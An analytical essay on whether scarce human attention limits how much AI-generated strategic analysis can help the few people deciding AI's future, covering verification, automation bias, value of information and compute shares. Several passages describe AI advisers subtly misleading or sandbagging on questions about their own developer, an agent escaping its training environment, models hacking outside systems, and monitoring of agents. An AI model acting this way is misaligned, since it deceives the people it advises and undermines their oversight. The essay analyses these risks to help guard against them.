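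Governments could have AI systems do the reading and make a few people responsible for the conclusions. Whether this saves enough attention depends on how much those people have to check.

### An agency for governments, and the public

Finnveden would like a government agency that is non-partisan "in practice and not only in name". It would use AI to inform government decisions, or openly review whether other departments' AI systems were truth-seeking. He also wants as many people as possible to have a technically competent institution they trust. Organisations with different politics could each check the same central AI project, or each train their own truth-seeking AI and see where the answers agreed.

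Agreement between a left-wing and a right-wing institute would be informative, since they have opposite reasons to object to a finding. But it would be slow to arrange, and institutes that trained their systems on the same data could agree because they shared the same errors.

Ajeya Cotra raised an objection in another context that also applies to the agency. Discussing whether AI companies should report their internal progress to a government body or to everyone, she told 80,000 Hours that a body of ten or even fifty people would find it very hard to interpret the evidence quickly and well, to be confident enough to sound an alarm, and to make anyone listen. A public alarm needs common knowledge, which means that people know something and also know that everybody else knows it. Cotra would like outside experts, including prominent sceptics, to examine the data, because a sceptic who changed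 their mind in public would persuade people whom no agency could reach. She still thinks telling a government is better than telling nobody.

This objection is weaker against an agency that only advises ministers. A minister deciding whether to fund the repair of a software flaw needs one good adviser, and the public need not know about it. But a decision to slow AI development at great cost would need broad support. Delegation therefore works less well for the public than for officials, unless different groups of voters each have intermediaries they already trust.

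### Checking as the next limit

Catalini and colleagues think that the main limit on what AI can achieve will shift from intelligence to verification bandwidth, meaning people's capacity to check outcomes and take responsibility for them. In their economic model, the cost of automating a task falls as compute gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. They observe that the first widely used AI products generated chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. Strategic advice would fall into what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where work is cheap to automate but too costly to verify.

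They add that checkers learn by doing junior work, so a profession that automates its junior jobs will have fewer experts later. This matters if the transition lasts decades, but in a takeoff of a year or two, the experts already trained would still be working.

However, the amount of checking need not grow with the amount of analysis. Suppose 2 per cent of an AI system's recommendations have a serious flaw that an expert would recognise. Someone who checks 149 of them at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one flawed recommendation, whether the system has made a thousand or a million. Random checks are poor at finding rare failures, though. If one recommendation in a thousand is flawed, a 95 per cent chance of finding one takes about 3,000 checks. A system that misled people only about the decade's most important decision would pass almost any random audit.

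AI systems could do the checking too. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, considers what would happen if machine evaluation became abundant. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, makes quick, cheap decisions with probabilities attached, such as whether a document meets a standard. Its name refers to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that using coal more efficiently could increase the total amount burned. Hill suggests that cheap evaluation might likewise lead organisations to check much more. For example, a firm that now samples a tenth of its transactions might check them all. He presents this as a hypothesis that would hold only under certain conditions, and has not tested it.

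Even if Hill is right, people may end up with more to do. If a department checks 100 of its 1,000 weekly decisions and 5 per cent raise a query, staff have five queries to resolve. If an AI system checks all 1,000 and the rate stays the same, they have 50. At ten minutes each, that is over eight hours' work instead of 50 minutes. Hill expects the shortage to move to tasks such as choosing the right criteria, finding independent evidence and deciding which warnings deserve attention. Independent evidence matters because a checker that receives only the one-page brief on export controls can't notice that the brief omits the condition on page 140.

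Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the systems have the same blind spots. Hill cites an experiment by Kohli that shows how large this effect can be. Nine leading language models judged the same answers, and together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. If every pair of *n* judges has the same correlation *ρ* between their errors, they are worth

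*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Nine judges are worth two when *ρ* is about 0.44, and at that level even a thousand would be worth less than 2.3. The experiment covered one type of language task, so the correlation for policy questions could be higher or lower. Adding a different kind of evidence, or a person who knows the subject, would probably help more than adding a tenth model.

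Catalini's team and Hill therefore disagree less than their headline claims suggest. Catalini's team says that human verification will stay scarce, and Hill says that machine evaluation might become plentiful, but both doubt that machine evaluation can fully replace human verification.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematics offers an example of delegation in which verification takes almost no human effort. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, a claim from 1611 that the way greengrocers stack oranges wastes the least possible space. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the journal's referees were only 99 per cent certain of it. Hales then led a team that rewrote the proof so that software could check every logical step. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales et al., 2017) describes this work, which the team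 finished in 2014.

Such software applies a small set of fixed rules to each line, regardless of who wrote the line or why. Suppose an AI system wrote a proof of ten million lines in this form. At five seconds a line, a person would need about seven working years to read it, but a computer could check it without anyone reading it. People would still have to confirm that the statement at the end, a tiny part of the whole, is the one they wanted proved. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the proof would be hard information, so mathematicians could accept it without knowing whether the AI system shared their aims.

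Policy advice has no such checker, because its conclusions depend on facts about the world, guesses about other people and the decision-maker's values. In the export-control example, a computer could confirm that a 30 per cent chance of the allies joining gives an expected score of −1.2, and that the brief describes a quoted law correctly, but not that the 30 per cent is right or that losing domestic sales deserves a score of −6.

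Extra inference can still make advice easier to verify. An AI adviser could cite a source for every factual claim, publish the code of its simulations and register forecasts that will resolve within months. The human checkers could then spend all their time on the assumptions that no machine can check.

### When the trusted adviser is wrong

People tend to check an adviser less once they trust it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored a simulated flight. Those with an automated aid that was usually right caught 59 per cent of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. Those with the aid also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, although other instruments showed that they were wrong.

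Expertise reduces this automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced ones classified 80 per cent and 20 per cent correctly.

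It is less clear that people defer to machines more than to other people. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. They found no sign that participants followed an algorithm's advice more readily than identical advice from a human expert, so replacing a trusted human adviser with an AI might not make a minister more gullible. Accountability also seems to help. In a later flight experiment by Skitka's team, people whom the researchers held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer of these errors.

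An adviser can also quietly do less than its best on some subjects. Suppose an AI system makes serious mistakes in 10 per cent of its memos on most questions, but in 16 per cent of those on how to regulate its own developer. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, a tester needs about 490 memos of each kind. An official who read 27 memos a week would take about 36 weeks to read all 980, and would also need a reliable grade for each one. Departments are unlikely to discover such failures by themselves, so the testing has to happen before they adopt a tool.

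Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes two larger risks. One is trust lock-in, in which people come to depend on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust, and the tool helps keep them dependent, for example by praising itself and criticizing its rivals. This could happen because someone with an agenda built the tool or because a mediocre product came first. The other is epistemic misalignment, in which a powerful tool steers people away from the truth in ways they can't detect. A briefing tool trained to persuade its readers might do this.

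Forethought expects epistemic misalignment to affect forecasting tools least and conceptual research tools most. Strategic advice involves both kinds of work. It might combine a forecast of chip exports in 2028, which can eventually be checked against the actual figures, with a judgement that national security matters more than trade, which no later data will settle.

To guard against lock-in, Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can inspect, with records that could settle a dispute about which tool deserves trust. Organisations that can't afford to build such tools could publish evaluations of them instead. Forethought doubts that holding back would help, because some tool will have the advantage of being first, and leaving that position to careless developers would be worse.

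Finnveden proposes a test for misleading advice. A team would make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible, and people would use it to forecast events over the following months. If their forecasts turned out terrible and they hadn't noticed anything wrong, everyone should assume that an AI system with bad intentions could mislead them too. The test could also show which safeguards work. But it covers only questions whose answers can be checked, so an adviser might pass and still mislead people about values or the distant future.

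Cotra thinks that people slow the work down if they check everything AI systems produce, but give the systems the power to take over if they stop checking. She sees no easy way around this dilemma, and thinks developers have to combine several techniques, such as inspecting a model's internal workings and limiting what it can do, until relying on its output is reasonable.

### Keeping the ability to overrule

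People could also lose influence by delegating, even if every adviser were honest. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems could fill most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. Human influence could then decline, perhaps irreversibly, without any AI system seizing power.

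Each step towards this might look sensible. Ministers who follow good AI advice would get better results than those who work things out for themselves, and voters would reward them for it. Fewer officials would bother to learn a subject in depth. In Aghion and Tirole's model, *E* would fall towards zero. The minister would still sign every decision and could legally reject any of them, but would never know enough to do so. Finnveden mentions a related worry, that people will have less reason to hold accurate beliefs once AI systems make the decisions that matter.

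The argument is about long-run incentives, and nobody has yet seen a state that doesn't need its people. The same technology could spread influence more widely. An opposition politician with a good AI adviser could question a minister who has thousands of civil servants. Finnveden wants governments, opposition parties and AI companies to get these tools at about the same time, so they can check one another.

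Decision-makers can also delegate while keeping some control. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the adviser acts without prior approval but the boss can stop the action afterwards, though doing so has drawbacks. The boss then intervenes only when the stakes are high, and doesn't have to study every proposal. This works only if someone in the office can still tell when an action is going badly wrong.

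A department could test whether it still has that ability. A few times a year, its staff could work through a real decision before seeing the AI system's advice, then compare the answers. If the staff's answer were worse but they could understand why, the department would have good evidence that delegation was helping. If nobody could produce an answer, the department would know that it could no longer overrule its adviser on that subject.

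## Concentrating analysis on the few decisions that matter

A minister who wants to be able to overrule advisers doesn't need that ability on every subject. The remaining reply to the attention argument is that a few choices by a few people carry most of the stakes, so a small amount of attention may be enough if it goes to those choices. Just under nine hours a week comes to roughly 450 hours a year. An official who delegated everything else could give 150 hours to each of three decisions, enough to read 900 ten-minute memos on each, but it's hard to know which three to choose.

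### What an hour of attention is worth

One way to choose is to work out the value of information for each decision, the expected gain from learning more before choosing. Suppose a company has to decide whether to release a new AI system. Releasing it gains 10 points if the system is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous, while withholding it scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the system is dangerous, the expected score from releasing it is

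10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110*p*.

Without further information, the company should release the system if *p* is below one in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

Perfect information would tell the company for certain whether the system is safe. If *p* is 10 per cent, releasing the system scores −1 on average, so the company withholds it and gets 0. If it could learn the truth first, it would release the system in the nine cases out of ten where it is safe and score 9 on average, so the information is worth 9. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the company scores 9.89 on average by releasing the system without further information and 9.99 with perfect information, so the information is worth only 0.1.

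| Chance of danger | Best choice without information | Expected score | Expected score with perfect information | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | 9.89 | 9.99 | 0.10 |
| 1% | Release | 8.90 | 9.90 | 1.00 |
| 10% | Withhold | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 50% | Withhold | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 99% | Withhold | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If an hour of an executive's attention were enough to learn the truth in every case, the hour would be worth ninety times as much in the 10 per cent row as in the 0.1 per cent row, even though the possible loss is 100 points in every row. A high-stakes decision is therefore worth studying only if it is uncertain enough for the answer to change what the company does.

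The contrast is even greater when information is imperfect. Suppose a safety test catches 90 per cent of dangerous systems but fails 10 per cent of safe ones. If a system has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, a company that releases only systems that pass can expect 7.1 points, instead of 0 without the test. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the test is worthless, because even a system that failed it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the company would release it anyway.

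A serious weakness of this method is that people have to use their own estimate of *p*. An executive who believes the danger is 0.1 per cent, when the evidence justifies 10 per cent, will calculate that even perfect information is worth only a tenth of a point and won't look for any. The company will then release the system and can expect to lose a point. With perfect information it could have expected to gain nine, so the information was worth ten points.

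### Who makes the largest choices about AI

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate inside both companies about whether to release their strongest models, keep them for internal use or stop training new ones. Executives make the release decision, sometimes with their boards, so probably no more than twenty people at each company have a real say.

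Government has a smaller part in this decision. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets federal officials examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers take part voluntarily, according to Newsday (2026). *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Between the postponement and the signing, an analysis of whether vetting would slow American companies down had to reach only Trump.

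A company can slow down alone, at least briefly. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. The company says this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A lasting slowdown would need several companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then proposed industry-wide limits, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three or four chief executives could start a slowdown, but they could not make everyone else join it.

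The people who decide when to hand tasks to AI are much harder to count. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their successors without needing people. A company's head of research can set a policy on when to hand over tasks, but hundreds of engineers and managers also make a small part of the decision each time they accept work that no person has reviewed.

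Developers also have to decide what their AI systems should work on. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) predicts that as AI automates research, the allocation of compute will increasingly determine which applications advance fastest. It therefore recommends winning the support of the company leaders and officials who control that allocation.

Some agreements among rivals involve very few people. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page, deliberately light-touch pact. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026) names six executives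 who attended. Each of these six and the president would have needed only a few minutes to read the text. A binding agreement would involve many more people. A treaty with China, for example, would need the votes of up to 67 American senators and the consent of China's leaders.

Not counting the engineers and legislators, perhaps one or two hundred people make these decisions. They are few enough that either government could easily afford five full-time human analysts for each of them.

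But everyone else who wants to influence AI is trying to reach the same people. If 500 organisations each send a chief executive one excellent ten-minute memo on the next release, reading them all takes 83 hours. Forethought makes a related point in recommending that people build AI tools, which they can do in parallel instead of "jostling for position around a small number of important levers". Concentrating analysis on a few decisions can therefore be right for the people who make them but a poor policy for a new adviser when hundreds of others are already competing for their attention.

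### Unforced errors

Better analysis will improve these decisions only if the people making them would otherwise get them wrong for lack of it. In his essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden argues that many would, and that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". He thinks nearly all powerful people want to avoid a takeover, but many underestimate how likely it is. His own estimate of the risk would fall by more than half if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about it. He makes the same argument about human extinction, because he strongly suspects that the powerful people who don't want it could stop the few who do.

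Better analysis would produce that result only if it corrected people's beliefs and they were then willing and able to act on them. Finnveden's estimate assumes that beliefs are already accurate. Suppose that the risk of a takeover is 20 per cent and that accurate beliefs would cut it to 8. If a programme of strategic analysis has a one in ten chance of making the right people's beliefs accurate, it reduces the risk by 1.2 percentage points. That would still be a very large benefit from a few thousand hours of work, but it is a tenth of the 12-point reduction a reader might take from the original claim.

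Several of the employees who spoke to Mills said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, which would be an unforced error in Finnveden's sense. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and more analysis won't do much about an incentive like that. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the executives had received the warnings but may have disbelieved them or had reasons not to act.

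The term comes from tennis, where an error is forced if the opponent's shot caused it. AI companies similarly describe some of their own risk-taking as forced by rivals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the company wants rivals to adopt them too so that cautious developers don't fall behind. An executive who estimated the danger perfectly could still carry on, reasoning that stopping alone would only give a less careful rival the lead. Correcting one executive's beliefs would not change that, but correcting everyone's might, because governments and rivals that all saw the danger would find it easier to agree on a limit. Finnveden was writing about people's beliefs in general, so his claim still partly holds.

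It is also unclear which beliefs are accurate. Amodei thinks people can make the risks of AI very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough. Both have studied the question for years, so another hundred hours of reading would probably not resolve their disagreement. The company in the worked example should go ahead if the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, but not if it is 20 per cent. Analysts could help most here by designing a test whose result Amodei and Mowshowitz would interpret in the same way.

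Finnveden says that political and self-serving pressures distort beliefs today and won't go away automatically. He suggests that people may be readier to adopt a good method of finding the truth before they learn that it will contradict them. An AI company could therefore commit to using a forecasting system, and to publishing the results, before the system has made any forecast about the company's next model.

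### A launch decision in 1986

On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA held a telephone conference about whether to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Florida was expecting a freezing night. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. More than thirty engineers and managers discussed this one risk for about two and a half hours, so they focused on the right decision while they could still change it.

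Thiokol at first advised against launching if the joints were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the evidence, because O-rings had been damaged on a warm day as well as on cold ones. Thiokol's managers and engineers then talked privately for half an hour. One manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

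The comparison that night covered only flights with damaged O-rings. When a presidential commission added the undamaged flights, it found that O-rings had suffered damage on all four launches below 65°F (18°C) but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones less than once in 200 times. That calculation takes a few minutes. It slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission could choose the cutoff between cold and warm after seeing the data.

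In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the records of the earlier flights to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. Their estimate was at least 13 per cent at 31°F (−1°C), the temperature they used for the launch, and about 2 per cent at 60°F (16°C). With the scores from the worked example, launching that morning was worth −4.3 and waiting for a warmer day was worth 7.8.

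Another three hours discussing the same charts might not have helped, because the charts left out the flights that revealed the pattern. An AI system with access to the flight records could have drawn the full chart in seconds. That would have been an excellent use of inference, and the people on the call could have understood the chart at a glance.

They would still have had to pass it on to the senior officials who gave final approval for the launch. The commission found that these officials did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. It thought the officials would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts, though it may have been too confident about that because it knew the outcome.

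### Finding the decision in time

The cold forecast made it obvious which risk to discuss that night, but the launch decision may not have been the one that mattered most. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after several earlier flights, including a bad case in January 1985, and each time NASA had kept flying, which looked like a routine choice at the time. An hour of careful analysis after any of those flights might have saved the crew, with much less pressure on everyone involved.

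OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a similar case. The company presented it as a research preview and, according to former director Helen Toner, did not tell its board in advance. A week before the release, few people would have listed it among the decade's pivotal decisions about AI.

Concentration can still pay when people are bad at picking the right decisions. Suppose that one decision in a hundred is pivotal and that an hour spent on it is worth 90 points, compared with 1 point for an hour spent on any other. An official who spreads hours at random gets an average of 1.9 points an hour. One whose picks are wrong nine times out of ten gets 9.9. (This assumes that the last hour on a decision is worth as much as the first, which flatters concentration.)

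Making a first selection also takes attention, but not much. An official who spent five minutes on each of 500 decisions would use about 42 hours, less than a tenth of the year's budget. Five minutes is enough to notice that a decision is large, but not always that a routine one is dangerous. AI could do much of this work. Forethought imagines tools that trace the consequences of every new piece of information through a knowledge base and highlight where the strategy may need a serious rethink. In January 1985, such a tool could have used a great deal of inference to produce one line saying that the coldest launch so far had also done some of the worst damage to the O-rings.

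Any such tool will miss some pivotal decisions. If there are three a year and it catches 80 per cent of them, it will miss about one every 20 months. An office can protect itself a little by keeping some hours free for matters that junior staff insist on raising, even when the tool ranks those matters low. Crises will also take up attention before anyone has ranked them.

Some harm comes from choices too small to deserve attention by themselves. Suppose engineers at an AI company make a thousand separate decisions to let an AI system do something unsupervised, and each carries a 0.01 per cent chance of the disaster, a loss of 100 points. Perfect information about any one decision would be worth a hundredth of a point, so nobody would spend an hour on it, but together the decisions carry a 9.5 per cent chance of disaster.

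The company could deal with this through one rule covering all thousand choices, such as a limit on what AI systems may do without review. Executives could justify spending hours on that rule, but not on any single choice. Amodei's proposed speed limit would work this way, and so would OpenAI's suggestion that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. But someone first has to notice that the small choices add up, which is hard for the engineers who make them one at a time.

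### Who chooses what to consider

The person or system that selects the few decisions gains power over all of them, partly by choosing which options are considered. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and Mills reports that unreleased models have already caused serious incidents. Suppose that a dangerous model kept inside the company does a third as much harm as a released one, and that keeping a safe one gains nothing. At a 10 per cent chance of danger, keeping the model scores about −3.3, releasing it scores −1, and shutting it down scores 0. An adviser could, without writing anything false, lead a careful executive to release the model by omitting the option to shut it down.

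The order of the options can matter as much. Suppose three board members rank them as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Release | Keep internal | Shut down |
| Ben | Keep internal | Shut down | Release |
| Cara | Shut down | Release | Keep internal |

Cara would rather release the model than let the company have a powerful system that outsiders can't examine. Two of the three people prefer release to keeping the model internal, two prefer keeping it internal to shutting it down, and two prefer shutting it down to release. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. A chair who knows everyone's preferences can therefore get any of the three results, even when everyone is fully informed and votes honestly.

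An AI system that prepares the agenda would have the same power and could use it every week. Developers also have a commercial reason to train their systems not to raise doubts about the next model. A board could limit this power by letting any member add an option or a decision to the list, asking a second system from another developer to draw up a list of its own, and publishing what both systems left out. Members would have more to read, but comparing two lists of ten decisions takes minutes.

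A small group also has no right to make some choices alone, however well informed it is. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to letting the AI industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. OpenAI concedes part of the point. According to Constantin, it says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if one broke it.

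Without studying those details, voters can still decide whether they want a limit and leave legislators to set it, much as they do with taxes. Even that takes some attention from tens of millions of people who mostly give public affairs very little, and 150 hours of a minister's time can't replace it. A few executives could agree on a limit in an afternoon, but the next government could drop it just as quickly if the public had never accepted the reasons for it.

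## How much compute analysis can use before attention runs out

One or two hundred people make most of the largest choices about AI, and they can read only a tiny part of what AI systems could write for them. Because they can read so little, preparing what they do read well would take only a small share of a large developer's compute. If attention is the limit, compute beyond that share would achieve little, but that is no reason to withhold the share itself.

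### The first unit and the last

Take a developer that could spend up to 4 per cent of its AI labour on strategic analysis. The first 0.4 per cent would improve decisions by 50 points on some agreed scale, and the other 3.6 per cent would add 20. In its best alternative use, each percentage point of labour is worth 10 points. (These numbers are invented.)

| Share spent on analysis | Gain from analysis | Gain from using the rest of the 4% elsewhere | Total |
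|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.4% | 50 | 36 | 86 |
| 4% | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The best option would have been to keep a tenth of the programme and use the rest of its resources elsewhere, as its critics say. But its supporters are also right that the full programme is better than none, so cancelling it would be the worst of the three options.

Ajeya Cotra similarly told 80,000 Hours that companies and governments can choose how much AI labour goes into making better AI, anywhere from nearly all of it (the default) to none (a full pause).

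### A hundred readers and 100,000 AI workers

Cotra's example of a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers allows a rough estimate of the share of compute that analysis can use before human attention runs out. The estimate depends on five assumptions.

1. The company has 100,000 AI workers, each as productive per hour as a very capable person. This is Cotra's round number, which she used only as an illustration.
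2. They work all day and all night, which gives 2.4 million AI-hours a day.
3. They serve 100 decision-makers, each of whom spends one hour a day on the results. That is seven hours a week, slightly less than the central estimate of nine for a senior official.
4. Each of those hours takes either 100 or 1,000 AI-hours to prepare. Both figures are guesses.
5. No two decision-makers share any preparation.

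| Decision-makers | AI-hours of preparation per human hour | AI-hours a day | Share of the company's AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 417% |

At the higher ratio, a skilled person would need about six months of full-time work to prepare one hour of reading or conversation. That is a lot by present standards. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), cites OpenAI's figure of 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in its research organisation. Much less preparation might be enough. Cotra guessed that 100 AI workers, 0.1 per cent of the total, might go to safety. A team of that size would give each of the hundred decision-makers 24 AI-hours a day, the equivalent of three full-time advisers.

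With 10,000 decision-makers, enough to include many legislators, agency heads and company directors, the lower ratio would take 42 per cent of the company's labour, and the higher ratio would take more than four times the labour it has. These figures assume that no two of them share any analysis, which is unrealistic for such a large group. If the 10,000 were working on 500 questions between them, the company could use 1,000 AI-hours a day on each question and another ten to tailor the results to each reader, which would take 25 per cent of its labour. With only 50 questions, it would take about 6 per cent.

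The answer also depends on the size of the AI workforce. According to Pistillo and colleagues, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. If each agent counted as one of Cotra's workers, which is generous, serving 100 decision-makers would take 1.4 or 14 per cent of the agents' time. The attention argument is most convincing in a takeoff, because this share would shrink. If the number of AI workers doubled every six months while the number of readers and the ratio stayed the same, a 4 per cent share would fall to 1 per cent within a year.

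### Where the compute would come from

Other uses of compute have diminishing returns too. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a company that spends 50 per cent of its compute on capability research, 5 per cent on safety research and 45 per cent on serving customers. Gan assumes that if the company halved the share for capability research, that research would still run at about 71 per cent of its former pace.

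In Gan's main scenario, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the company's compute doubles every six months. If the company moved 4 percentage points of its compute from capability research to analysis throughout the takeoff, the takeoff would end about two weeks later. Moving 0.4 points would delay it by little more than a day. A company with a rival close behind might refuse to accept a two-week delay, but officials with a backlog of decisions would probably welcome the extra time. Taking the 4 points from safety research would do far more damage, because safety would have only 1 point left.

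Even 4 per cent is modest compared with what some people want companies to set aside for safety. Gan notes that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had then secured to aligning superintelligence, over four years. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that American companies might have to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving only 5 per cent for capability research. They would have to publish most of the safety research. Analysis for governments would presumably count as serving customers, so it would fit within the 70 per cent.

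Pledges of this kind are hard to enforce. When Cotra spoke in October 2025, the companies' safety plans included no figure for how much AI labour they would redirect, and she doubted that regulators had the technical depth to say what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project relies on publication to address this, because a company that secretly used its safety compute for capability research would have to share the results with its competitors. Strategic analysis for a government often couldn't be published, but the government would at least know whether it had received any.

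### Analysis that nobody has to read

The estimate covers only preparation for a human reader. Some analysis can improve decisions with little or no extra reading, and it could use far more compute before attention became the limit.

Developers can spend compute on building better tools. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of studies by Metaculus, includes a survey of people who entered bots in an autumn 2025 tournament. Prizewinning bots called a language model about 28 times per question on average, compared with 7 times for the others. The top 15 spent about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 for the bottom half. Good software around the model helped about as much as nine months of progress in the models. Different people built these bots, so the better entrants may have been more skilful. Even at $1.40 each, a thousand forecasts a day would cost only about half a million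 dollars a year.

Testing the tools can use much more compute. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought suggests training models only on text written before a certain date, so researchers can test forecasting methods on later events whose outcomes the models cannot know.

AI systems can also check one piece of advice against another. A forecasting system that answers questions separately may give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5 per cent of the vote than by at least 1 per cent, which is impossible. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had a language model write related questions for each original one, such as its opposite and stricter or looser versions. A system using GPT-5.1 forecast all of them. A smaller model, trained for this task, then used the forecasts and the reasoning behind them to revise the probabilities together.

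This method reduced the error of the original forecasts by 9.3 per cent and the contradictions by 82 to 90 per cent. Averaging ten ordinary runs on the same question reduced the error by only 6.6 per cent. Forcing the numbers to be consistent without looking at the reasons reduced it by 2.8 per cent, so most of the benefit came from comparing the reasons. A user still sees one probability per question, however many the system generated to produce it. Consistent forecasts can all be wrong, and the method handles only a few kinds of logical relationship.

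Monitoring for warning signs is another use with a huge input and a small output. An AI system might follow a thousand indicators every day, from chip shipments to reports of unusual illness, and alert an official only when one looked alarming. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would send ten false alerts a day, and checking them at ten minutes each would take more than the official's whole hour. If a second system investigated each alert and threw out 95 per cent of the false ones, the official would get one false alert every two days. Anthropic already monitors its own agents in a similar way. Pistillo and colleagues report that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people review about 50 of them after AI systems have filtered and summarised the rest. A filter this strict may also throw out a real warning.

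The quality of the monitoring may become the limit before anyone's attention does. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) notes that intelligence analysts work with scarce, inconsistent data and that individual people's decisions are hard to model. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models produced worse forecasts of the range of outcomes when a quantity grew faster than linearly and the trend might suddenly change, as with epidemics and hyperinflation. Scoring the same forecasts on a single yes-or-no threshold hid the problem. Many trends worth watching in a takeoff would have these features.

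Finally, other AI systems can use analysis directly. A system that patches software could rely on a forecast of which flaws attackers will find first. Systems negotiating for two governments could search possible agreements for terms that each side would accept, as Forethought suggests. A treaty with 20 clauses and two wordings for each has more than a million versions, but the diplomats might need to see only three.

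Premise 2 fails in these cases, but humans give up some control. A human can safely let a machine decide the order of software patches if a bad choice does little harm, but not whether to cut off a foreign country's access to chips.

### Compute, trust and ground truth

Forethought's 2026 essay gives a broader list of possible limits on these tools. Two years earlier, according to Forethought, the main obstacle was the quality of the underlying models. By 2026, existing models were good enough for many useful tools, and the main obstacle was the work of building them. As AI takes over that work, Forethought expects the next limits to be compute, adoption and trust, and ground truth (some way to tell whether an answer is right).

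The list includes attention only as part of the adoption problem, which covers both officials who are too busy to open a tool and those who don't believe it. The compute limit counts against the attention argument, since more compute would help wherever compute was the obstacle. Forethought expects compute to be a limit when developers run automated research, do experiments or train specialised models, all of which improve a tool rather than produce more for its users to read.

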